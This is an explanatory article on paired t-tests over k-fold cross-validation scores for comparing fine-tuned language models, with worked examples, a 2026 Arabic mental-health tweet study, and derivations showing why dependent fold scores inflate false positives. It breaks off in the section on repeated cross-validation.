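# Paired t-tests on cross-validation scores for comparing fine-tuned language models

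## How the test is run on fine-tuned models

A paired t-test on cross-validation scores is a statistical method for deciding whether one way of training a machine-learning model works better than another. Researchers train both versions several times on different portions of the same data, score each pair on the portion they held back, and test whether the average difference in score is too large to attribute to chance. In work on language models, they usually use it to test a claim that a new model classifies text better than an established one. The test takes almost no computation compared with the training, and any statistics package can run it. Its weakness is that a t-test requires differences that are independent of one another, which cross-validation does not produce.

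### Fine-tuning and its scores

A language model is a neural network that learns from text. During pretraining, it learns from a very large body of unlabelled text, for instance by predicting masked words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled for one task. From here on, a *trained model* means the fixed set of weights that a single fine-tuning run produces. A *training procedure* means the combination of pretrained model, data handling, settings and stopping rule used to produce it.

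Fine-tuning is still used for classification, although large general-purpose models can now do many classification tasks without any labelled examples. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to classify Reddit users' responses to misinformation outperformed large models given only instructions.

Labelled data sets for fine-tuning are often small because people have to make the labels. *BanglishDepYT* (2026), on detecting depression in Bengali comments, had 163,217 unlabelled comments to learn from but only 700 labelled ones for fine-tuning. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) lists well-cited language data sets of similar size: the medical set ACI-Bench has 207 examples, the legal set CUAD has 510, and PubMedQA has 1,000.

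The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. It can hide failure on rare classes, so many papers also report F1. For a given class, precision P is the share of the model's positive calls that are right, recall R is the share of true cases that the model finds, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, whatever their size. Suppose one of six classes makes up 6.5% of the data, and a model misses every case in that class but labels all others correctly. Accuracy is 93.5%, but macro-F1 is at most five sixths, or 83.3%.

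### Cross-validation

With little data, a single split into training and test examples is a poor basis for comparing models. If 200 of 2,000 labelled examples are held back for testing, a model whose true accuracy is 85% could easily score anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on which examples are held back. A larger test set would make the score less variable but leave fewer examples for training.

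K-fold cross-validation avoids this by rotating the test set. The researcher splits the data into k disjoint parts, called folds, then trains on all but one and tests on the one left out. This repeats until every fold has been the test set. With k = 10, each run trains on 90% of the data, yet every example is tested exactly once. The usual advice is to use 5 or 10 folds, according to *Cross-validation*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that 10 was also the most common choice in its field.

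Comparing two procedures over ten folds takes twenty fine-tuning runs, while a single split takes two. The extra computing time may be one reason cross-validation is less common than its reputation suggests. Eve and his colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare machine-learning studies in which fewer than 14% reportedly used it. But each run is short when the data set is small, so the method is most practical for small data sets, which are also where it is most needed.

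### The statistical vocabulary

Two procedures will almost never get identical scores, even if neither is better. A significance test starts from the *null hypothesis*, normally that there is no real difference, and measures how badly the data fit it. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) defines the null hypothesis for this kind of comparison more carefully, as the hypothesis that the two procedures have the same probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn example after training on a randomly drawn training set of a fixed size.

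The *p-value* is the usual measure of misfit. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define it in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed value if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p ≤ 0.05.

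A test's *false-positive rate*, or type I error rate, is how often it reports a difference when none exists. A test at the 5% level should keep this rate at 5%. Its *power* is how often it reports a difference that does exist. A test can easily gain power by allowing more false positives, so high power means little unless the false-positive rate is at or below the chosen level.

The formula requires two more terms. The *standard error* is the standard deviation that an average would show if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times. For k independent measurements with standard deviation s, it is s/√k. This expression requires independence, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, states it only for independent replicates. The *t distribution* describes how far an average falls from its true value, in standard errors, when s is estimated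 from a few measurements. It has fatter tails than the normal curve, and they get fatter as the number of measurements falls. In the table from NIST (2015), the US standards institute, 95% of the distribution lies within 2.26 standard errors of zero for ten measurements (nine "degrees of freedom", one fewer than the number of measurements) and within 2.78 for five, compared with 1.96 for the normal curve.

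### The recipe

To compare procedure A with procedure B:

1. Divide the labelled data at random into k folds of equal size, and keep the same folds for both procedures.
2. Leave out fold i. Fine-tune A on the remaining k−1 folds, starting from its pretrained weights, then do the same with B.
3. Score both trained models on fold i and record the *fold difference*, dᵢ = score of B − score of A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every fold, going back to the pretrained weights each time.
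5. Compute the mean difference d̄ and the standard deviation of the differences, s = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (k − 1)].
6. Compute

   t = d̄ / (s/√k)

   and look up the two-sided p-value in the t distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom.

This is the *uncorrected fold t-test*. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Matched or Paired Samples* explains that the data in a paired test are the differences, and that an ordinary t-test then checks whether their mean is zero.

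Pairing is worth having because some folds are harder than others. If fold 3 happens to contain a lot of sarcastic or mislabelled tweets, both models will do badly on it, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared dip. The variance of a difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more closely the two scores rise and fall together from fold to fold, the smaller s becomes and the smaller the improvement that the test can pick out. Both procedures also train on the same examples in each round, so neither gets a luckier training set than the other.

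### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and they will serve for comparing other methods later on. A researcher has 2,000 labelled examples and runs ten-fold cross-validation, so each test fold holds 200 examples and one example is worth half a percentage point of accuracy. The fold differences, in points, are:

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
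| B − A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

B scores higher on eight folds and A on two. The differences sum to 11.0 points, so their mean is 1.10. B therefore gets 22 more of the data set's 2,000 examples right.

The squared deviations from the mean add up to 16.9. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives s = 1.37, so the standard error is 1.37/√10 = 0.433 and t = 1.10/0.433 = 2.54. In the row for nine degrees of freedom in Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution*, this falls between 2.398 and 2.821, which correspond to two-sided p-values of 0.04 and 0.02. The p-value is about 0.03.

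The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that the test would not reject at the 5% level. Here it is 1.10 ± 2.26 × 0.433, or about 0.12 to 2.08 points. A typical paper would report that B improves accuracy by 1.1 points (p = 0.03). The interval is more informative because it includes both improvements too small to notice and improvements that might justify switching models.

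A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that A and B are equally good. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that it is true. Greenland et al. list this misreading first in their long list.

### The test in a 2026 study

Almalki, Alharigy and colleagues (2026) used the test in *MentalMARBERT* to choose a base model for detecting mental health disorders in Arabic tweets. Four experts in psychology and mental health sorted 50,670 tweets, a large data set for the field, into depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and "none". The classes are uneven, from 16,416 tweets for "none" to 3,307 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the team used macro-F1 as its main score.

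The candidates were three pretrained Arabic models, AraBERT, CAMeLBERT and MARBERT. The team gave each of them further pretraining on about 250,000 unlabelled tweets about mental health, and asked whether this helped. Every version then went through the same kind of fine-tuning, in two stages: one classifier separated "disorder" from "none", and a second named the disorder. The researchers used five stratified folds, meaning folds that each keep the class proportions of the full data, and ran a two-sided paired t-test on the five fold differences at the 0.05 level. These are the average scores before and after the extra pretraining, in per cent, with the p-value for each change:

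| Base model | Accuracy | p (accuracy) | Macro-F1 | p (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 86.66 → 87.22 | 0.159 | 85.24 → 85.20 | 0.683 |
| CAMeLBERT | 86.68 → 86.69 | 0.788 | 85.30 → 85.25 | 0.453 |
| MARBERT | 86.75 → 87.78 | 0.001 | 85.37 → 86.17 | 0.0309 |

The paper's text gives the p-value for MARBERT's accuracy as below 0.001. The team also tested precision and recall, where the only significant change was a 1.5-point gain in CAMeLBERT's recall (p = 0.0028).

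Before the extra pretraining, the three models were nearly tied. Afterwards, the adapted MARBERT, named MentalMARBERT, had the highest macro-F1 and became the base for all later experiments. The researchers relied heavily on the p-value of 0.0309 in choosing it, describing the result as "confirming that the observed gain is not due to random variation". No p-value can confirm this, even when all the test's assumptions hold.

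The paper reports averages and p-values but not the five fold differences behind them. A reader can still estimate the uncertainty from the reported gain of 0.8 points of macro-F1 and its p-value of 0.0309. With four degrees of freedom, that p-value corresponds to a t of about 3.27, so the standard error is about 0.24 points. Under the test's assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.1 to 1.5 points.

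A later comparison in the same study shows how much pairing can matter. Almalki and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With a single six-way classifier, full fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 87.03% with a standard deviation of 0.44 points across folds, and LoRA reached 86.70% with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. An unpaired t-test on these two sets of five scores would give a t of only about 1.3 and a p above 0.2. The paired test gave p = 0.0207, which implies a t of about 3.7. For both results to hold, the two sets of scores must have had a correlation of around 0.9 across folds.

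Pairing does not always help this much. *Mamba-based state-space modeling with window attention for explainable multi-class gastrointestinal disease diagnosis* (2026), a study of endoscopic images, reports scores for each of five folds. The correlation between the two models' scores is zero, so pairing does not raise t. The t of 10.46 comes from a gap of more than four points between the models.

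### What the test takes for granted

The p-value is reliable only to the extent that the fold differences are roughly normally distributed, have the same variance, and are independent.

The paired t-test assumes that the differences between the two models' fold scores are normally distributed, but this is usually the least serious concern. A fold's accuracy is an average over many examples (200 in the worked example and about 10,000 in the Arabic study), and such averages tend to be approximately normal. Macro-F1 is less likely to be when a class has only a few cases in each fold. Five or ten differences are too few to check normality with much confidence.

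Equal variance is plausible when the folds are the same size and similar in make-up. Stratification helps keep their make-up similar, but according to scikit-learn, it can also artificially shrink the spread of scores between folds, so that the spread no longer reflects the real uncertainty about rare classes. If the spread of the differences shrinks too, s will be too small and t too large.

Cross-validation scores violate the t-test's independence assumption because the training sets overlap and each fold used for testing in one round is used for training in all the others. According to scikit-learn's *Statistical comparison of models using grid search*, the test therefore underestimates the variance and produces more false positives than it should.

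Some researchers acknowledge this, as the endoscopy study does in calling its p-values "indicative rather than strictly exact", but most do not adjust for it. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, searched five years of papers in journals with an impact factor of at least 15 and found 1,875 that compared the performance of models. More than half of those papers did not clearly apply a test or report a confidence interval. There were 210 that tested results from individual folds and described the test well enough to judge, and 204 of them (97%) used a test that treats the folds as independent. The paired t-test was one of the two most common. The 97% applies only to those 210 papers and is weak evidence about the others, but one would expect these journals to have the strictest statistical review.

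Under Greenland and colleagues' definition of the p-value, a small value is a sign that something in the full set of assumptions fits the data badly, but it doesn't identify which part. In the worked example, p = 0.03 could mean that B is better than A. It could also mean that the ten differences carry less information than ten independent ones would, in which case the standard error of 0.433 is too small and the t of 2.54 is too large.

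## What is being compared: trained models or training procedures

Even if the p-value of 0.03 in the worked example reflects a real advantage for B, it is unclear what "B" refers to. Ten-fold cross-validation trained ten versions of B, each on a different 1,800 of the 2,000 examples. The researcher will normally discard all ten, train B once more on the full data set and release that model, which was not tested during cross-validation. "B beats A" could be a claim about the released model, about how B tends to perform when trained on these 2,000 examples, or about how B tends to perform when trained on data sets of this size.

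### Three claims

Write B(D, ξ) for the trained model that procedure B produces from the training set D with the seed ξ, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The model's *prediction error* is its average loss L on new examples (x, y) from the same source as the training data:

PE_B(D, ξ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) ], where f = B(D, ξ).

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this is the share of future examples that the model will get wrong. It is a fixed number for a given set of weights, although a finite test set can only estimate it. The *expected prediction error* averages it over random training sets of n examples and over seeds:

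EPE_B(n) = E_D,ξ [ PE_B(D, ξ) ], where D has n examples.

The three claims are then:

- *The model claim:* one particular trained model from B has a lower prediction error than one particular trained model from A.
- *The data-set claim:* when both procedures train on the data set at hand, B has the lower prediction error on average over seeds.
- *The procedure claim:* EPE_B(n) is lower than EPE_A(n), so B is better on average over training sets of size n as well as over seeds.

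The procedure claim can be true while the model claim is false. Suppose B's true advantage varies across training sets and seeds, following a roughly normal distribution with a mean of 1.1 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. B will then produce the worse model in about one case in seven.

Papers often support a claim about a training procedure with evidence about a single trained model. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) gives the example of a paper that says logistic regression performs well on a problem, which is a claim about a procedure, and supports it with the held-out score of one fitted model.

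Dietterich drew the same line in 1998, as part of a list of nine statistical questions about machine learning. Four of them ask how accurate a single model or procedure is, and Question 9 asks which procedure will do better in new domains. The other four concern comparisons within one domain:

| Question | What is compared | Labelled data | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two trained models | Enough for a separate test set | Test both models on that set |
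| 4 | Two trained models | Small data set, all used for training | No direct answer; some researchers answer Question 8 instead |
| 7 | Two procedures | Large data set | Train on several disjoint training sets, test on one common test set |
| 8 | Two procedures | Small data set | Reuse the data, for instance by cross-validation |

The uncorrected fold t-test is meant to answer Question 8, and its null hypothesis is that the procedure claim is false. The list has no separate question for the data-set claim. That claim is the same as the model claim when the training procedure makes no random choices, but every fine-tuning run involves random choices.

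### Four sources of variation

Dietterich gives four reasons why one procedure can score higher than another without being better. The test sample may happen to suit it. The training sample may happen to suit it, since adding or deleting a few examples can greatly change some trained models. Its random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network, may have turned out well. Finally, some test labels may be wrong.

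Label noise also limits scores: if 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, no procedure can be expected to get below 5% measured error. With two classes and a random share η of labels flipped, a true accuracy gap g shrinks on average to (1 − 2η)g, so 5% noise reduces a gap of 1.1 points to about 1.0.

Which of these a test must cover depends on the claim:

| Source of variation | Model claim | Data-set claim | Procedure claim |
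|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label noise in the test set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal randomness (seeds) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training sample | No | No | Yes |

A large enough test set deals with the first two rows, because a researcher can work out from the individual test results how much the score would change with a different sample. For the last two rows, the researcher has to run the training several times and measure how much the results vary, because a test set of any size gives no information about them.

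Cross-validation runs the training several times, and the fold differences reflect all four sources of variation at once. But the training sets overlap (any two in the worked example share 1,600 of their 1,800 examples), so the spread of the differences poorly estimates how much the result would change with entirely new training data.

### Training on less data than the final model

Each test fold is a fresh sample for the models that trained without it. The expected error on fold i is therefore exactly the expected prediction error at the size of the training set, and averaging over the folds leaves this unchanged:

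E[cross-validation error] = EPE(n(1 − 1/k)).

Overlap between the training sets affects the variance of the average but not this expectation. In the worked example, the 1.10-point difference is an unbiased estimate of B's average advantage with 1,800 training examples, but the researcher wants to know the advantage with 2,000.

Cross-validation trains on less data than the full set, which usually makes the estimate for a single procedure slightly pessimistic. In a comparison, this bias cancels out if it is equal for both procedures, but not if one of them gains more from the extra data. Dietterich therefore states the assumption that the relative difference between the procedures changes slowly with the size of the training set. Researchers can check this by repeating the comparison on smaller training sets, but they cannot check it directly at the full size.

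A *learning curve* plots expected prediction error against the number of training examples. Take two invented curves, in percentage points of error:

small model: 12 + 120/√n  large model: 9 + 250/√n.

The small model learns quickly and levels off early. The large one performs worse at first but overtakes it at about 1,880 examples.

| Training examples | Small model | Large model | Better model, and by how much |
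|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (two folds) | 15.79 | 16.91 | Small, 1.11 |
| 1,600 (five folds) | 15.00 | 15.25 | Small, 0.25 |
| 1,800 (ten folds) | 14.83 | 14.89 | Small, 0.06 |
| 2,000 (full data set) | 14.68 | 14.59 | Large, 0.09 |
| 20,000 (later expansion) | 12.85 | 10.77 | Large, 2.08 |

Ten-fold cross-validation picks the wrong model for 2,000 examples here, but that model scores less than a tenth of a point below the better one. The gap is small because ten-fold cross-validation trains on 1,800 examples, and smooth learning curves that cross between 1,800 and 2,000 must already be close together. Two-fold cross-validation, which trains on 1,000, is more misleading because it shows a 1.1-point lead for a model that is slightly worse when trained on the full data. Using the ranking to choose a model for a data set ten times larger would lose the most points.

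Such crossings are common on real data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 data sets, with logistic regression ahead on small training sets. In another comparison, the curves for naive Bayes and logistic regression crossed on 7 of 15 data sets.

The ranking of fine-tuned language models can also change with the amount of training data. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on training sets of 200 to about 1.6 million examples. In one four-model comparison, Cerebras-GPT-256M looked best at around 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT-124M was better after training on all the data. Across the 30 models on FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, the correlation with scores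 from the full data was 0.61 for scores from an eighth of the data and only 0.16 for scores from 1/512. For translation and summarisation, the correlations at an eighth were above 0.93. Training on an eighth of the data leaves out seven-eighths, while ten-fold cross-validation leaves out only a tenth, so these results are more a warning about pilot studies on small subsets than about cross-validation.

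The reassurance about close curves depends on the curves being smooth. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for 24 learning methods on tabular data and found that about 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that more data sometimes increased the error or that the gains did not steadily diminish. The share was 28% for the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. A few curves showed sudden improvements. Fine-tuning on text may differ, but a researcher who suspects a sudden jump near the full size should use more folds.

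### What cross-validation estimates

The average error over the folds is an unbiased estimate of the procedure's expected prediction error at the reduced training-set size, but it can also be a decent estimate of another quantity. In a 2004 paper on the variance of cross-validation, Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet discussed the score both as an estimate of the prediction error of the model trained on this data set, which practitioners tend to want, and as an estimate of the procedure's expected prediction error.

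Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, prove that the second reading fits better in one classical setting. They consider a linear model with normally distributed noise of constant variance, fitted by least squares and scored by squared error. The proof has three steps:

1. The true prediction error of the fitted model depends on the data only through its estimated coefficients.
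2. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted ones. Adding any linear function of the inputs to the outcomes shifts all the predictions by the same amounts, so the score stays the same.
3. In this model, the coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed.

Given the inputs, the cross-validation score is independent of the trained model's true error. A score from a different data set with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes would estimate that error equally well.

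How much this matters depends on the number of coefficients. If that number stays fixed while the data set grows, the gap between prediction error and expected prediction error soon becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, and the score estimates both equally well. If the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the data but stays below the number of examples, the gap remains relevant and the correlation between the score and the model's prediction error goes to zero.

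The theorem does not cover fine-tuned language models, which are not linear, usually have far more weights than there are training examples, and are usually scored by accuracy or F1. But Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that observed the same weak relationship in other settings, so it would be unwise to infer much from a high cross-validation score about whether the final run went better or worse than average.

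The cross-validation average can still be the best available estimate of a specific model's performance. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, estimate the error of one model by combining its own held-out score with the average score over many other splits. Their simpler estimator weights the held-out score by 1/σ² and the cross-validation average by 1/τ², where σ² is the sampling variance of the held-out score and τ² is the variance of true performance between models from different splits. For a model with about 85% accuracy and 200 test examples, σ is 2.5 points. If τ were 1 point, the model's own score would get 14% of the weight. In a test on bicycle-rental data, the cross-validation average was much more accurate than the held-out score when the held-out set was small, but less accurate when the training set was small and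 the models differed more.

The two readings call for different error bars. When the score and the model's own error are uncorrelated, as in the large linear models, the expected squared gap between them is approximately

bias² + Var(cross-validation score) + Var(PE).

An interval for the expected prediction error has to allow for the first two terms, while one for the released model has to allow for all three and is therefore wider. The same applies to differences. If the standard error of 0.433 in the worked example is accepted as correct, and B's true advantage varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across retrainings on new data, the standard error for the released pair is √(0.433² + 0.5²) = 0.66 points, and a 95% interval around 1.10 includes zero.

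The model claim is harder to test with cross-validation because the model is judged by the scores of other models, which widens the interval. With a separate test set, the researcher measures the released model itself, so the weights are fixed and the third term disappears.

Another, intermediate target is the average prediction error of the k models trained during cross-validation. Some interval methods estimate this average, but they need stability assumptions to relate it to anything a reader would use.

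### A deployment case and a research case

A company with 2,000 labelled customer complaints might want to sort new ones automatically. It would train one model, freeze the weights and use them for a year. Like the maker of a blood-cell classifier in Dietterich's paper, it needs the claim about the trained model. How B would have done if trained on a different 2,000 complaints matters to the company only as evidence about that model.

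The direct test is to train both models on all 2,000 examples and compare them on newly collected and labelled complaints. This can be expensive. If exactly one of the models is right on a tenth of complaints, the standard error of the accuracy difference on m new examples is about 31.6/√m points, or 1.4 points for 500 examples. A true gap of 1.1 points equals 1.96 standard errors only with about 3,200 new labels, and even then the chance of a significant result is only about one half. The company could instead hold back some of its original data for testing, but if it then retrains on everything, the model it releases is again untested.

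So the company may have to rely on the procedure claim and choose B because B usually does better. This is sensible if the two models cost the same to run, even without a significant p-value. If B costs three times as much, a new test set may be worth paying for.

Suppose a research team proposes a new recipe for fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples. Readers will apply the recipe to their own data rather than use the team's weights. The team therefore needs to support a claim about the training procedure, and its test has to account for variation in training samples and seeds. The team also has to state what the procedure includes. Eve and colleagues include hyperparameter search, early stopping and checkpoint selection, provided that these steps use only the training data of each split. If the recipe begins with further pretraining, as in the Arabic study of mental health tweets, and the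 team does this once before cross-validation, the scores don't reflect how results would vary between pretraining runs. The test then supports a claim only about fine-tuning from that one checkpoint.

The procedure claim is much harder to establish without assumptions. Luo and Barber study black-box tests, which can run a procedure any number of times but use no knowledge of how it works. They prove that if such a test controls its false-positive rate for every procedure and every data source, it has little power unless the available data are many times larger than the training size in question. With 2,000 examples, ten-fold cross-validation trains on 1,800, so the ratio is only about 1.1. Assuming that the procedure is stable removes this limit only if the stability is so strong that the trained models hardly vary. Any useful fold-based test of the procedure claim therefore relies on further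 assumptions about the procedures or the data.

A team with more data can rely on fewer assumptions. The Arabic study's 50,670 tweets would provide 20 separate training sets of 2,000 and leave 10,670 tweets for testing. This is the approach to Question 7. Because the training sets do not overlap, the variation in results between them shows directly how much the comparison depends on the training sample. The analysis still has to allow for the shared test set, and the answer applies only to tweets of this kind and to training sets of 2,000, not 50,000. To claim that its recipe works on other tasks, which is Question 9, the team needs several data sets.

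## Why fold scores are not independent

A researcher with only 2,000 labelled examples rarely has enough data for separate training sets, so cross-validation reuses the same examples. Ten-fold cross-validation tests on each example once and trains on it nine times, so one unusual example can affect the difference between the two models' scores on all ten folds.

### Two links between the folds

The first reason fold scores are dependent is that their training sets overlap. Any two training sets share k−2 of the k folds. At k = 10 they share 80% of all examples, or 8/9 of each training set, and at k = 5 they share 60%, or three quarters of each training set. Suppose a set of customer complaints contains unusually many clear examples of a rare category, and B learns more from them than A does. Each training set contains most of these examples, so B's lead will be larger than usual in every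 round.

Fold scores are also linked because each test fold is part of the training set in every other round. If annotators mislabelled many examples in fold 3, the scores on fold 3 will suffer, and the models tested on the other nine folds will be trained on the same wrong labels. This link remains even at k = 2, where the two training sets share no examples, because each half is used to train the models tested on the other half.

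The ten fold differences are not independent, because each depends on the training folds as well as the test fold, and therefore on all 2,000 examples. Disjoint test folds, which ensure that no example is scored twice, would be enough for independence if the trained models were fixed in advance.

A tiny case makes this easy to check by hand. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, study a procedure that ignores the inputs and always predicts the more common label in its training set. Give it four examples whose labels are coin flips, and use four folds of one example each. The possible results are:

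| Labels | Probability | Test examples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two 0s and two 1s | 6/16 | 4 of 4 |
| Three alike, one different | 8/16 | 1 of 4 |
| All alike | 2/16 | 0 of 4 |

In the first row, holding out a 1 leaves two 0s and one 1 for training, so the procedure predicts 0 and gets the held-out 1 wrong. The same happens in reverse for each 0, so all four tests fail together. The true error of every trained model is exactly one half, because new labels are coin flips too. The fold scores are strongly dependent even though the test folds are disjoint and the models are equally accurate.

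### Three numbers behind the variance

The dependence has a simple structure, which Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) worked out in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. For each example i, let eᵢ be 1 if only procedure B is right, −1 if only procedure A is right, and 0 otherwise. The n examples are split into k folds of size m = n/k, so the mean fold difference d̄ is the average of all n values of eᵢ.

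If the examples come independently from the same source and their order doesn't matter to the training procedures, any two examples in the same fold are in the same position as any other such pair. So are any two examples in different folds. The full table of n × n covariances therefore contains only three distinct numbers:

- σ² is the variance of eᵢ for a single example.
- ω is the covariance of eᵢ and eⱼ for two examples in the same fold.
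- γ is the covariance of eᵢ and eⱼ for two examples in different folds.

The within-fold covariance ω exists because the same pair of trained models labels both examples. It equals the variance of B's true advantage across training runs, so it cannot be negative. The between-fold covariance γ comes from the two links and can have either sign. Drawing a fresh seed for each fold can raise ω but adds nothing to γ, because the seeds are independent.

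To get the variance of d̄, add up the whole table and divide by n². Each row has one σ², m−1 entries equal to ω and n−m entries equal to γ, so

Var(d̄) = σ²/n + (m−1)ω/n + (n−m)γ/n.

The last term is easy to underestimate. In the worked example, n = 2,000 and m = 200, so the formula divides σ² by 2,000 but multiplies γ by 0.9. Even if γ is only 1/2,000 of σ², it adds 90% as much to the variance as σ² does. A correlation of 0.0005 between two examples is negligible on its own, but these correlations add up because each example is paired with 1,800 examples in other folds.

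### How far the t-test falls short

The t-test works with fold differences, so it helps to rewrite the variance at that level. A single fold difference has variance

v = [σ² + (m−1)ω]/m,

and two fold differences have covariance γ. The shortfall then follows in three steps:

1. The true variance of the mean is Var(d̄) = v/k + (k−1)γ/k.
2. The sample variance s² is half the average squared gap between two fold differences. The expected squared gap is 2v − 2γ, so E[s²] = v − γ.
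3. The t-test estimates the variance of the mean by s²/k, which on average equals v/k − γ/k. Subtracting this from the true variance leaves (k−1)γ/k + γ/k = γ.

On average, the t-test's variance estimate is therefore too small by exactly γ. The within-fold covariance ω does not bias the estimate, because s² is computed from fold averages and so already includes ω.

When γ is positive, the fold differences vary as if each were the sum of B's true advantage, a random shift with variance γ common to all folds, and fold-specific noise. The common shift changes d̄ but not s², because s² depends only on the gaps between the fold differences, which the shift leaves unchanged.

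The example of four coin flips confirms the result. In it, γ is 0.125 and the true variance of the cross-validation error is 0.156. The estimate s²/k is 0 when all four tests fail or all succeed, and 0.0625 when one fails, so its average is 0.031. This is 0.125 below the true variance, a gap equal to γ. When all four tests fail, the estimate is 0 even though the measured error, 100%, is then furthest from the true error.

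Larger cases are easier to judge by the correlation between fold differences, ρ = γ/v. Zeng and colleagues state step 2 in this form: the sample variance is on average the true variance times 1 − ρ. The true variance of the mean is therefore

(1 + (k−1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)

times the average estimate. With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, this is 1.9/0.9 = 2.11. The standard error is too small by a factor of about √2.11 = 1.45, so t is too large by the same factor. A test at the 5% level should require a t of 2.26, but in effect it requires only 2.26/1.45 = 1.56. If the fold differences are normally distributed, a t with nine degrees of freedom exceeds this in either direction about 15% of the time. The same calculation for other correlations at k = 10 gives:

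| Correlation ρ | True variance ÷ average estimate | False-positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.53 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 3.50 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 5.29 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 51% |

The worked example had t = 2.54 and p = 0.03. A correlation of just 0.025 would raise its p-value above 0.05.

### Why the data cannot supply the correction

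The differences from ten folds do not contain enough information to estimate γ and add it back. They provide only a sample mean and a sample variance, as Zeng and colleagues point out, but the problem has three unknowns: the true mean, the true variance and the correlation. A small variance with no correlation and a large variance with a strong correlation can produce the same spread between folds.

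Going back to the 2,000 individual errors does not help either. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator of Var(d̄) computed from the cross-validation errors is unbiased for all distributions. In outline:

1. Write the estimator as a power series in the errors. The variance of d̄ involves only products of two errors, so for the expectations to match under every distribution, the estimator must also be a weighted sum of products eᵢeⱼ.
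2. The expected value of eᵢeⱼ is the covariance plus μ², where μ is the true mean difference. Let a be the total weight on the squares eᵢ², b the total weight on pairs within a fold, and c the total weight on pairs from different folds. The estimator's expectation is then

   a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

3. For this to equal Var(d̄) whatever the values of σ², ω and γ, the weights must be a = 1/n, b = (m−1)/n and c = (n−m)/n.
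4. For μ² to drop out, the weights must satisfy a + b + c = 0. But the three values in step 3 add up to 1.

If we assume μ = 0, as under the null hypothesis, step 4 no longer rules out the weights in step 3. But the natural estimator with those weights is d̄², and dividing d̄ by the square root of d̄² gives 1 or −1 for any data, which is useless as a test.

One data set gives only one draw of the common shift. Bengio and Grandvalet formalize this by splitting the n errors into uncorrelated components: n−k for variation within folds, k−1 for variation between folds, and one for the overall mean. The first two groups usually contain several values each, so their variances can be estimated, but the variance of the overall-mean component cannot be estimated from its single value. The t-test in effect uses the variance of the between-fold components instead, which is lower than that of the overall-mean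 component when γ is positive.

The theorem does not rule out estimators with a small bias, designs whose training sets share no examples, or methods that assume something about γ. The corrected t-test, for instance, assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in each test fold.

Any correction computed from ordinary cross-validation errors needs an outside assumption about γ, the covariance between two fold scores. The general limits on γ are too wide to serve as that assumption. Bengio and Grandvalet show that γ must lie between −v/(k−1) and v, where v is the variance of one fold score and k is the number of folds. For ten folds, this allows any correlation from −0.11 to 1.

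### Repeating cross-validation makes the test worse

Researchers often repeat ten-fold cross-validation with new random folds and average the results. This improves the estimate itself by removing some of the luck in how the folds were drawn. Eve and colleagues measured the benefit for random subsampling, which draws a new train/test split each time. In their simulations with 1,000 training examples, using 200 splits reduced the noise from testing as much as using a test set 4.8 times larger for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and ten times larger for a small neural network.

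The variance falls only to a floor, however. For K random splits it is

σ²_HO/K + (K−1)τ/K,

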